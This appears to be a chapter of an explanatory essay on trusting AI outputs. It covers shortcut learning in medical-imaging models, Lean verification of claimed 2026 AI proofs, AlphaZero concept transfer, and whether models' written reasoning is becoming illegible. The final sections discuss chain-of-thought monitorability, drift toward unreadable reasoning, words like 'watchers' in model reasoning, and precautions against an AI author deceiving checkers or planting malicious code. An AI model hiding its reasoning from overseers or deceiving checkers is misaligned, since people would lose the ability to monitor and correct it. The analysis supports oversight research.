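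But testing a model in a new hospital does not always reveal a shortcut. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks the way many research groups were then training COVID-19 detectors. They took 408 X-rays of infected patients from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 X-rays of other patients from the NIH. Since the two groups of images came from different places, the networks could use any difference between the sources as a sign of COVID-19. The networks lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

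Heat maps suggested that the networks were using left and right markers, the edges of the images and the position of patients' shoulders. To check this, DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between an X-ray of an infected patient and one of an uninfected patient. The network's estimated odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the uninfected patient and fell by a factor of about 280 for the infected one. When they swapped random patches of the same size 1,000 times, hardly any of the swaps had as large an effect.

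They also found clues that work in more than one hospital, such as a patient's sex, which networks could recognise in both sets of images. If more men than women have COVID-19 in two cities, a network that only recognises men will do better than chance in both, and a test in the second city will make the network look as if it had learned something about the disease.

Such a shortcut can be dangerous even if it tests well at every hospital. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a tube into the chest. A network may learn to detect the tube because it is easier to detect than the collapse. It would then score well at any hospital that tests it on patients already in treatment, but in an emergency department it might miss undiagnosed patients, who have no tube yet. A test on untreated patients would expose the problem, but somebody would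 have to think of running it.

DeGrave and colleagues conclude that hospitals should not use such models without methods for explaining them, but their evidence supports a more modest conclusion. The heat maps helped them decide where to look, but swapping the markers, a test of inputs and outputs, showed what the network was using. Heat maps are useful when nobody has guessed the shortcut, but they can't guarantee that there isn't another one.

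Removing the shortcuts people know about may not be enough either. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* describes cropping X-rays to show only the lungs in an attempt to remove such shortcuts, but the networks still used differences between the sources of the images. According to *Challenges of AI driven diagnosis of chest X-rays transmitted through smart phones*, a systematic review concluded that COVID-19 detectors for X-rays and CT scans had no potential clinical use because of methodological flaws and biases.

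### Race in X-ray images

In the X-ray studies above, researchers could name at least some of the clues. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021) reports an ability that the researchers could not explain at all. They trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images alone, which radiologists can't do. For chest X-rays, the AUC was between 0.96 and 0.99, and between 0.89 and 0.98 on images from other hospitals.

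The researchers tested several explanations for how the networks predicted race. Body mass index predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses reached at most 0.61. Removing the brightest parts of the image, which hold information about bone density, made little difference, and neither did blanking out any one of nine squares. The networks could still predict race when the images were filtered until the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that they were X-rays. Five radiologists examined heat maps and found no region that consistently mattered.

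A network trained to detect disease might also pick up information about a patient's race, and its diagnoses might then depend on race. To investigate this, Banerjee and colleagues took a network trained only to detect disease, replaced its last layer with one trained to predict race, and kept the rest frozen. The modified network identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.86.

This shows that the network's internal computation contained information about race, but not that its diagnoses depended on that information. Banerjee and colleagues warn that if a model misclassified all Black patients, radiologists looking at the same images could not tell. That is true of a radiologist examining one X-ray at a time, but a hospital that records race and later learns which patients were ill could compare the model's error rates for Black and White patients. The comparison would clearly show an error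 on that scale.

The error to look for is underdiagnosis, which *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* defines as wrongly calling a patient healthy. That patient may then go without treatment. In *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) used 127,118 chest X-rays to look for bias. They inspected whether the features a model extracts from an image differ by sex and race, then tested how well it detected disease in each group. The disease detection test matters most for patients, because a difference in the features may be harmless.

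Understanding a model's computation might still help people repair it if it fails such a test. Banerjee and colleagues could remove the information about race only by degrading the images so badly that they would expect the networks to become much worse at detecting disease too. They recommend that people look for unequal results and that developers train models to equalise them. People can do both without knowing how a network recognises race, but they need records of patients' race, which the radiologists who use these systems usually don't see. Banerjee and colleagues add that the public regulatory documents for approved products don't report results for relevant patient groups.

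### Cost in place of need

Health systems in the United States use commercial algorithms to choose patients with complex needs for extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019) examined one that affected millions of people. Among patients with the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. Correcting the difference would have raised the percentage of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5.

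The algorithm predicted the cost of a patient's care rather than how ill the patient was. Suppose two people are equally sick, but one sees a specialist every month while the other lives far from a clinic and rarely goes. Care for the first costs $10,000 a year, and care for the second costs $6,000. An algorithm that predicts both costs perfectly will give the second patient a lower score, although she needs at least as much help. Many Black patients were in her position because they had less access to care.

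The researchers found the bias by comparing the algorithm's scores with patients' health. Tracing its internal computation would have helped little, because even a short formula that every doctor understood could have had the same fault. An accuracy test that compared predicted costs with actual costs would not have helped either. The health systems needed to know which quantity the algorithm predicted and why that quantity was a poor measure of need. A buyer could have asked the supplier about this before using the algorithm.

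### How the faults came to light

| Case | What revealed the fault | Would understanding the internal computation have changed the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia risk (Caruana and colleagues) | Reading a simpler model | Probably; fear of hidden faults kept the networks out of use |
| Pneumonia X-rays (Zech and colleagues) | Tests in other hospitals and with altered disease rates | Probably not; the test results were reason enough for caution |
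| COVID-19 X-rays (DeGrave and colleagues) | Tests in other hospitals, then heat maps and altered images | Possibly, for shortcuts that also work in new hospitals |
| Race in X-rays (Banerjee and colleagues) | Tests of what networks could predict; inspection found no cause | Unclear; error rates for each group matter more |
| Extra care (*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*) | Comparing scores with patients' health | No; knowing what it predicted would have been enough |

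Nobody in these five cases traced a network's internal computation from beginning to end. Most of the useful knowledge was about the data, the quantity the model predicted, and the way hospitals treat patients. This supports those who put testing before understanding, but a general accuracy score is a poor test, because the asthma rule and the cost algorithm could both have scored well on it.

These cases are not a fair sample, though, because they include only faults that researchers could find with the methods they had. A fault that only a full account of the internal computation could reveal would be missing. Some of the tests also came late. The algorithm for extra care was already in wide use when researchers compared its scores with patients' health, whereas researchers on the pneumonia project found the asthma rule before any patient was at risk.

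### Questioning a language model

A language model is harder to test in these ways because it does not produce a single score that a hospital can compare with a later diagnosis. In an article for Warwick Business School, Nick Chater, a behavioural scientist, and Simon Myers, a professor of mathematical genomics, propose that people question such a model much as they question one another. A user can ask what the answer would be if one assumption changed, look for contradictions between related answers, and challenge the model on any that appear.

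People trust one another without inspecting each other's brains, each of which has around 100 billion neurons. They often invent reasons for their choices afterwards, without meaning to deceive anyone. Other people cope with this by comparing what someone says on different occasions and asking further questions.

A user can test whether a model's answer depends on an assumption by changing the assumption and asking again, much like changing the asthma entry in a patient's record. This works only if the user thinks of the right fact to change. The model's own explanation is much weaker evidence, because it may not match what the model computed, as with Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59.

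A lack of contradictions proves little about accuracy, since a model can give the same wrong answer every time. Chater and Myers also admit that a capable system might pass all these checks and be unreliable, or be trying to deceive its users. They therefore think research into the internal computation remains important for safety and for finding faults, even if most users can decide how far to trust a model by questioning it.

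## Can people safely use results they do not understand?

Questioning a language model gives its user only weak evidence that an answer is right. Mathematicians can get much stronger evidence, because a computer can check every step of a proof that nobody has read. They have disagreed since the 1970s about whether such a check is enough, and in 2026 AI systems produced several enormous proofs that raise the same question.

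### The four-colour theorem

In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two regions with a common border have the same colour. They supposed that some map needs five colours and considered the smallest such map. They showed, largely by hand, that this map must contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. A computer then checked the arrangements for more than 1,000 hours and showed, for each one, that if a map containing it needed five colours, some smaller map would too. This contradicts the assumption that the original map was the smallest, so no map needs five colours.

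The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that accepting the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem meant changing what counts as a proof. Earlier proofs were surveyable, meaning a mathematician could go through every step and see that the conclusion followed. Nobody could check the computer's part this way. Mathematicians believed it because they trusted the machine and its program, and that trust came from experience, like a physicist's trust in an instrument.

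Tymoczko imagined a community of Martian mathematicians with one genius, Simon. At first Simon publishes proofs that the others can follow. Later his proofs become too long for them, but his record is so good that they come to accept "Simon says" as a proof. Tymoczko thought that appealing to a computer is the same kind of argument, although people have better grounds for trusting computers than the Martians have for trusting Simon.

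Paul Teller replied in *Computer Proof* (1980) that surveying is a way of finding out whether something is a proof, not part of what makes it one. In his view, Appel and Haken had used a new method of checking without changing the concept of proof. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out in *The Four-Color Theorem and Mathematical Proof* (1980) that mathematicians had always relied on empirical evidence too. Someone who fills ten pages with calculations trusts her own accuracy, and her readers often trust it too.

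The history of the four color theorem also shows that a proof can be wrong even when people can check all of it themselves. Alfred Kempe published a short proof in 1879, and mathematicians accepted it for 11 years before Percy Heawood found the mistake. The computer-assisted proof has held up better. Four other mathematicians published a simpler version with 633 arrangements in 1997, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier announced a version written in code that a program could check from beginning to end.

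Simon is still a good comparison for an AI system that announces a theorem and supports it only with a long text. If a program like the one Gonthier used has checked the proof, mathematicians don't need to consider the author's record.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a proof assistant, a programming language in which people write mathematics for a computer to check. The author first writes a formal statement, which expresses the theorem in code, and then proves it. Here is a complete example:

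`theorem swap (P Q : Prop) (h : P ∧ Q) : Q ∧ P := ⟨h.2, h.1⟩`

The theorem is that if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true. P and Q can be any two propositions, ∧ means "and", and h is a proof that both are true. The claim, Q ∧ P, comes just before `:=`, and the proof term comes after it.

A proof term is an object built from simpler proofs. In Lean, a proof of "P and Q" is a pair whose first part proves P and whose second part proves Q. If h is such a pair, the term `⟨h.2, h.1⟩` is a new pair with the parts of h swapped.

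A small program called the kernel checks the term against the statement. A proof of Q ∧ P must contain a proof of Q followed by a proof of P. Here `h.2` proves Q and `h.1` proves P, so the kernel accepts the theorem. If the author had written `⟨h.1, h.2⟩` by mistake, the kernel would have rejected the theorem because `h.1` proves P, not Q.

People don't write long proof terms by hand. They use tactics, which are commands that build pieces of the term for them. OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* gives a school-level example, which is to prove that if x is less than 2 and |x − 2| = p, then x − p = 2 − 2p. A language model supplied the fact that |x − 2| = −(x − 2), which holds because x − 2 is negative, and a tactic for simple arithmetic completed the proof. It doesn't matter whether the model guessed that step, because the kernel checks the finished term regardless of where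 it came from.

Large proofs reuse smaller ones, many of them from Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems. Mathematicians drew up a "blueprint" for the prime number theorem. *From Trust to Verification* (Simons Foundation, 2026) describes it as a map of every formal statement and its dependencies. Volunteers with a few free hours could each prove one statement without following the rest.

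The kernel is also software, and Lean has had bugs. But Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. The article adds that a proof checker and an AI model are unlikely to fail in the same way, because the checker follows strict rules and the model is statistical.

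### What the kernel cannot catch

An author can cheat by declaring a new axiom, which Lean accepts without proof. Someone who declares the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom can then prove it in one line. An author can also write `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof. The American Institute of Mathematics has a file of open problems in which the Riemann hypothesis appears as a theorem with `sorry` in place of a proof. Neither is hard to find, because Lean can list everything a theorem assumes.

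It is harder to tell whether the formal statement says what people meant. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* calls this a translation that a person has to read. Suppose a bank wants a guarantee that no withdrawal can overdraw an account. A programmer writes b for the balance and w for the withdrawal, and Lean accepts this:

`theorem no_overdraft (b w : ℕ) : 0 ≤ b - w := Nat.zero_le _`

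The symbol ℕ stands for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. They include no negative numbers, so Lean defines 5 − 8 as 0 in ℕ. The theorem is therefore true but useless, because a customer with $5 can still withdraw $8. If the programmer had used ℤ, which includes the negative whole numbers, the statement would have been false and no proof would exist.

The bank could recheck this proof with ten kernels and never find the fault. To find it, the bank would have to read the statement and know how Lean defines subtraction. This suggests a better answer to Tymoczko than trust in computers alone: people must survey the statement and its definitions, but they can leave the proof, which is usually far longer, to the computer.

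### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, one of which is to determine whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, claims that it can. About 10,000 agents running on an unreleased model worked for 88 hours and found a vortex that spirals inward and speeds up while a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, took 17 more hours to translate the proof into Lean and verify it.

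Mathematicians have so far learned little from the 166-page paper. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complains that the paper doesn't explain which parts are important and which are routine. He also says the consensus is that the result is correct, because the Lean code compiles.

Some of the difficulty comes from bad writing rather than ideas beyond human reach. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the approach to two mathematicians in Spain, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They had built flows that break down by combining an infinite sequence of well-behaved layers, but the force this required was not smooth, and the remaining step was to make it smooth. Specialists already knew this strategy, even if they struggle with the manuscript.

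The paper and the Lean code also don't match. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) finds that at Lemma 8.6 the code proves a weaker estimate than the paper claims. It cites ChatGPT's agreement in support, which is weak evidence, but anyone with the training can compare the two passages. The final theorem may need only the weaker estimate, so the mismatch doesn't make it false. But the Lean check doesn't cover the paper's version of the lemma, so a mathematician who uses the stronger estimate in her own work is relying on a claim that no program has checked.

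UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, which summarises a BBC report, says that people have not yet verified OpenAI's solution with the same confidence as the later Riemann proof. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result on 20 November. Nobody outside their team had checked that result when Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* covered the announcement.

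### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it did not name. Boursorama's *Un modèle mystérieux d'OpenAI réalise des avancées en mathématiques* reports that they form 372 families, each with a main result and its consequences, and that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 open problems. Later counts were 719 manuscripts in Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* and 706 results in Understanding AI.

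Only some of the manuscripts come with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that some of the others might have problems. This warning is important because, over many attempts, even rare convincing mistakes can add up to a large share of the apparent solutions. Suppose a model correctly solves 300 of 4,000 problems and writes a convincing but wrong proof for 2 per cent of the remaining 3,700. That gives 74 wrong proofs, so about one in five of its apparent solutions is wrong.

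Readers may not be able to spot wrong proofs by eye. Clubic's *Une preuve produite par l'IA est-elle vraiment fiable ?* describes the Leiden Declaration, in which mathematicians warn that AI systems produce plausible arguments that are hard to distinguish from real proofs. A manuscript without a Lean proof still needs a specialist to check it, and until one does, its readers are in the position of the Martians. The mathematicians who advised OpenAI on the release called it the beginning of the process of human understanding, not its completion.

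### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize Problem, dates from 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which takes a complex number (a point on a plane) and returns another. The inputs for which it returns zero determine how far the count of prime numbers differs from a simple estimate. Some of these inputs are −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all the others lie on the vertical line where the first coordinate is 1/2.

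On 20 November, Alpöge posted a four-page note and a Lean proof that he had found with Claude. The proof has about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. Alpöge admits that he doesn't yet understand all its arguments, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The next day, the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib certified that the statement and the proof are correct.

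A faulty formal statement was less of a risk for the Riemann hypothesis than for Navier–Stokes, because people had written the statement before anyone had a proof. Loeffler and Stoll's *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that added it to Mathlib. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's library proves Mathlib's version.

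Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a detailed log of the checks. He found that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, so it does not assume the hypothesis. One independent checker accepted the proof in just under 28 minutes and another, called con-leche, in just over three, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026).

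Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes two further precautions that matter when an AI system is the author. Con-leche comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept an incorrect proof. The checkers also worked on an inert exported copy of the proof, which kept them away from any malicious code in the original files. A mathematician could therefore accept the result even if she suspected Claude of trying to deceive her.

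*Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that on 22 November Lean's official kernel was still rechecking the complete export, but none of the finished checks had found an error. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and also found none. In early December, the Clay Institute had not decided whether to award the prize. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

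Specialists currently have far better reason to rely on Alpöge's proof, even though nobody can read all of it, than on a rival proof by Alessandro Maria Masullo that they can read. Masullo wrote more than 900 pages without AI and shared them with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, reports that by Masullo's own account the manuscript is far from ready and has a number of problems.

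Many published theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis. A number theorist can now drop that assumption without reading the proof, and reading it would hardly make her results more reliable. In one of its October manuscripts, OpenAI claimed that no zero of the zeta function has real part greater than 7/8. The Riemann hypothesis implies this, so the claim is now secure even if the manuscript's argument is wrong.

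The number theorist lacks a method she could use on other problems. In Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery*, Terence Tao worries that AI companies are producing answers without insight into why an approach worked. He thinks that insight often matters more to the field than the answer. He also complains that the companies rarely disclose the approaches that failed. Both problems could slow mathematics, but they don't lead anyone to act on a false theorem.

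### Unfamiliar moves in Go and chess

Games provide another kind of check, because people can see who wins even when they don't understand the moves. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the board game Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its 37th move in the second game was so unusual that some commentators first thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo had estimated that a human player would make the move about once in 10,000 times. It won that game and the match, four games to one.

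The victory was good evidence that AlphaGo played well, but much weaker evidence that move 37 was a good move, since a strong player can win despite a mistake. In the fourth game, Lee played a move to which AlphaGo had assigned a very low probability, and AlphaGo then played badly and lost. A spectator who trusted every strange move because of move 37 would have misjudged that game.

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) investigated whether people can learn anything from such play. They studied AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program that had learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games.

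AlphaZero's network turns each chess position into a long list of numbers. The researchers treated a concept as a set of weights that converts this list into a single score, which is high when the concept is present. To find concepts, they took positions in which AlphaZero had considered several continuations and compared its preferred continuation with a worse one. They then had a computer search for weights that gave the preferred continuations higher scores, so nobody had to name or guess a concept in advance.

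To filter the concepts, the researchers first trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on examples of each one and kept the concepts that helped it choose the right moves in new positions. They then compared the patterns in AlphaZero's games with those in human games and dropped concepts that the human games captured just as well.

Four top grandmasters tried to solve puzzles based on the remaining concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's preferred moves in similar puzzles, without explanation in words, and tried a new set. All four found AlphaZero's move more often in the final set than in the first, with gains of 6 to 42 percentage points.

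So people could learn at least some of AlphaZero's unfamiliar play, but the evidence is thin. Each player solved only 12 to 16 puzzles in a set, so a gain of 6 points is one extra puzzle. No comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves, and the final puzzles may have been easier for some players. Answers counted as correct if they matched AlphaZero's, so the study measured agreement with the program rather than better results in games. The researchers also kept only concepts that a weaker network could learn, so they did not find out how much of AlphaZero's play cannot be taught.

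### Advice that nobody can check quickly

Formal checking can extend beyond mathematics when people can write down exactly what they want. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* describes how a team and its AI agents used Lean to prove that the encryption code in Signal, a messaging app, matches its specification. The agents wrote millions of lines of proof and flagged 1 per cent of the codebase for people to review. The proof guarantees only what the specification covers, so it won't protect someone who sends a message to the wrong person.

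Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", according to thezvi. According to Understanding AI, this ability may not extend far beyond fields such as mathematics and programming. Business strategy, public policy and long-term medical advice are hard to test definitively, so success in mathematics is poor evidence of how well AI will do in them.

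First, nobody can write the formal statement. Suppose a government asks an AI system how to improve its pensions. "Improve" might mean higher payments, lower taxes or fewer poor pensioners, and voters disagree about how to weigh these. The government could ask for the plan that leaves the most money in the pension fund in 2060, which is precise enough for a computer to calculate. But the best plan by that measure might be to pay pensioners almost nothing. Like the theorem about overdrafts, that plan would meet the stated condition without serving its purpose.

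A proof also contains everything needed to check it, while a pension plan's success depends on how people respond to it. Workers may retire early to avoid a new rule, or the next government may repeal it. AlphaZero could play millions of games and learn from its losses, but a country cannot go through the same decades both with and without the plan. Even if the pension fund is healthy in 2060, economists may disagree about whether the plan was the reason.

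When results take decades, people use measures they can observe sooner, and these can mislead them. In the 1980s, doctors gave some heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with such heartbeats were more likely to die. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial later found that two of the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, but patients who took these drugs died more than twice as often as those on a placebo. An AI system that learned from heart recordings alone would have recommended both drugs.

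The deflationary argument is that reasoning nobody can follow does no harm as long as people check the output. This works for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis but not for a pension plan, because people can check only parts of the plan, such as its arithmetic and the laws it cites. They can also try the plan in one region or choose a version that is easy to reverse. Small trials aren't always possible, though. A company with a hundred shops can test a pricing strategy in five of them, but it can't test a merger that way.

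An explanation is more valuable in these fields than in mathematics, provided that it makes results easier to check. Suppose an AI system recommends that healthy 45-year-olds take a daily pill to prevent dementia at 75. It would take 30 years to find out whether the pill worked. Without an explanation, doctors could test little except whether the pill is safe in the short term. If the system's explanation is that the pill works by lowering a certain protein, researchers can check now whether dementia is less common among people who have had low levels of that protein all their lives.

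## Is the reasoning that AI models write down becoming unreadable?

When nobody can check an answer quickly, as with the pension plan, a reader may turn to the reasoning the model wrote before answering. That helps only if people can read it. Reports of AI systems writing in their own language are older than reasoning models, and two of the best-known were false alarms.

### Two false alarms

In 2017, researchers at Facebook trained two chatbots to negotiate how to share some books, hats and balls. Each bot valued the objects differently, and its reward was the value of what it got. When the bots trained against each other, their English broke down. One wrote that balls "have zero to me to me to me" and kept repeating "to me". News outlets claimed that the bots had invented a secret language and that Facebook had shut them down in alarm.

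The bots did write odd sentences, because their reward depended only on the deal and they gained nothing by writing proper English. The repetition may have carried information, such as a quantity. The researchers intervened because they wanted bots that could bargain with people, not because they had to stop a conspiracy. They stopped updating one of the two bots once it had learned from human conversations, so the other had to stay intelligible to it.

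The second case came in 2022, when Giannis Daras and Alexandros Dimakis of the University of Texas at Austin asked DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, for two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles. The subtitles were gibberish. When the researchers entered one of the phrases, "Apoploe vesrreaitais", as a request, DALL-E 2 drew birds. They proposed that the system had a hidden vocabulary, and people on social media called it a secret language.

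Other users soon found that adding ordinary words to such phrases often changed what the software drew, whereas words in a language keep roughly the same meaning in new sentences. A likely explanation is that the software cuts unfamiliar words into short pieces. "Apo" and "plo" begin the scientific names of two bird families, Apodidae and Ploceidae, so a system that has learned from captions with those names will tend to draw birds when given those pieces.

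The DALL-E 2 case has little to do with how models reason. The Facebook case is more relevant, because developers also train reasoning models with rewards that depend on the result, not the wording.

### Does the strange text do any work?

Arun Jose's *Reasoning models sometimes output illegible chains of thought* (2025) found passages of apparent nonsense in the reasoning of several leading models, which then gave readable answers. He used another AI model to identify these passages. The problem was worse on harder questions. That may partly explain why Emmons and colleagues, who counted only chains of thought that led to correct answers, found almost no unreadable text in the models they scored.

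A strange passage may be a step that the answer depends on or only a by-product of training. To test this, researchers can delete the passage, have the model answer from the remaining text, and compare its accuracy. When Jose did this, accuracy fell by 53 per cent. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, take this as a sign that the text is useful to the model even if it looks like nonsense to people.

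Deletion alone can't settle the matter, though, because gaps in the text may lower a model's accuracy whatever was removed. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly with its full reasoning and 45 after researchers delete the strange passages. If it also drops to 45 when they delete the same amount of readable text, the strange passages matter no more than any others. The strange passages might also help even if they are meaningless, because every extra piece of text gives the model another run through its layers and so more time to compute. Researchers can test for this by replacing the strange passages with filler of the same length.

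Jose's other test suggests the opposite. He had models attempt the same questions repeatedly and found no correlation between how readable an attempt was and whether it succeeded. The two results are compatible, because a model may rely on a strange passage in one attempt and reach the same answer in plain language in the next. In that case the model uses the strange text but doesn't need it, and a developer might be able to favour the readable attempts with little loss of accuracy.

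Evidence from DeepSeek suggests that making a model's reasoning more readable can reduce its performance. Its experimental model R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. A reward for keeping to one language made the text easier to read but lowered performance, although DeepSeek described the loss as slight. Mixing languages is also a mild form of unreadability, since bilingual people do it too.

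The words that Apollo Research and OpenAI found in 2025, such as "watchers" and "illusions", are harder to judge. They appeared in reasoning about real tasks, so they may be shorthand, but we can't tell from examples alone whether an answer depended on them. A deletion test on those passages, or a test that replaced "watchers" with "human overseers", would be better evidence. Sullivan and Koller reproduce a later fragment that the evaluation organisation METR found in the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5. It contains the phrase "Ear illusions", stray quotation marks and then a clear remark about the final steps of the code.

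Most odd language is much milder than that. Users of Anthropic's models joke about "Claudish", such as "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means only owners can merge. Programmers find this irritating but can understand it.

### Why training can change the language

Sullivan and Koller call this change language drift and compare two ways of training a model. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked examples, including their reasoning. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model can write anything before its answer, and a program rewards it if the answer is correct.

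They measure drift with KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If P is the probability that a person would write a given response to a question, and Q is the probability that the model would, the KL divergence is the sum of P × ln(P/Q) over all possible responses. It is zero if the model writes each response as often as people do, and it grows without limit as Q approaches zero for any response that people do write.

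They prove three theorems with this measure. The first is that imitation limits drift, because the examples are a fixed distance from ordinary human writing. The second is that rewarding correct answers doesn't limit drift, because the reasoning can change in any way as long as the answers stay right. The third, more worrying theorem is that whatever limit a developer sets on drift, a looser one would allow a higher average reward. Sullivan and Koller conclude that developers can't keep improving models by rewarding correct answers without accepting more drift.

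That conclusion is stronger than the theorem supports, because the measure of drift covers answers as well as reasoning. Suppose people answer a question correctly 90 per cent of the time, and a model writes the same reasoning but is correct 99 per cent of the time. Its drift is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.99) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.01), or about 0.14. If the model is wrong only once in a million attempts, its drift is about 1.06. Drift grows without limit as errors become rarer, even if the reasoning stays perfectly readable.

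Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that all the drift in this theorem can come from the answers. They reply that on problems most people get wrong, a model that wrote the usual faulty reasoning and then the right answer would be using the words in a new sense. But a model could instead write a new, correct argument in plain language. The measure would count that as drift too, although any reader could follow it.

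Their experiments provide more direct evidence. They trained three small models, versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen, on school-level word problems, such as finding the total price of three $4 notebooks and two $2 pens. They ran each kind of training five times on each model, for 30 runs in total. To measure legibility, they cut off each chain of thought at different points and asked three other models to guess the final answer from that part alone, without the question. The more often the guesses matched the final answer, the easier the text was to follow.

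Llama's and Gemma's reasoning was harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after imitation, while Qwen's showed almost no difference. Sullivan and Koller's explanation is that Qwen could already solve many of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop once it had answered, whereas the other two had to learn something new. Separately trained copies of Llama and Gemma also had more trouble following one another's reasoning after reinforcement learning, which suggests that the copies had changed in different ways. So a developer can't assume that a separately trained copy of a model will interpret its reasoning well.

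The models used their chains of thought to reach their answers, but the odd language doesn't seem to have made them better at the task. Llama got 32 per cent of the problems right after imitation and 23 per cent after reinforcement learning, while Gemma got 24 and 12 per cent. Both models were more readable and more accurate after imitation, so drift looks like a by-product here. That offers little reassurance about the most advanced models, because there may be too few worked examples of the hardest problems to imitate.

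The study is small. It used one set of problems and three models with 1 to 1.5 billion weights, and only one of those models had little to learn. Other small models, not people, read the reasoning. Sullivan and Koller haven't yet tested their last theorem in an experiment.

### Readable text with missing steps

A chain of thought can also be hard to use because it leaves things out. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) tested this by showing a weaker model the first few per cent of a strong model's reasoning steps, letting it continue from there and recording whether it got the right answer. They repeated this with a little more of the reasoning each time, until the weaker model had seen all of it. A chain of thought scores well if the weaker model's accuracy, averaged over all these starting points, is high.

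The study used 84,396 chains of thought from 12 models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles from law school admission tests. More accurate models tended to write reasoning that was less useful to weaker models, but the correlation was weak (−0.39). The most accurate model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, ranked eleventh out of 12 for usefulness. There were clear exceptions, such as Kimi-K2-Thinking, which was among the four most accurate models and had the most useful reasoning.

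Here, the strong model leaves out text that would help the reader but that it evidently doesn't need itself. A mathematician does the same to her students when she writes "clearly" between two lines of a proof instead of showing the steps. This calls for a different remedy than a private vocabulary does, since the model may only need to write more, though that takes time and money. The weaker models benefited a lot from the reasoning of OpenReasoning-32B, which averaged 5,716 pieces of text per problem, and less from that of Gemma-3-12B, which averaged 686.

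The study also used weaker models as a stand-in for human readers, and its scores cover only problems that all the strong models solved. Roytburg and colleagues left out the leading commercial models because their suppliers release only summaries of the reasoning. Outsiders therefore can't run this test on the systems people worry about most.

### Recurrent depth in GPT-6 Astra

Korbak and colleagues based much of their case for monitoring on the fact that long reasoning in an ordinary transformer has to pass through the chain of thought. A design change called recurrent depth loosens that requirement, so a model can write down less of its reasoning. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in part of GPT-6 Astra, and that safety experts feared people would lose the ability to monitor the reasoning of AI agents sooner as a result.

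Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, illustrates the technique with Nanbeige4.2-3B, a model that runs its 22 layers twice before it writes each piece of text. The second pass almost doubles the computation but needs no extra memory, because it reuses the same weights. The model's developers found that further passes brought hardly any improvement.

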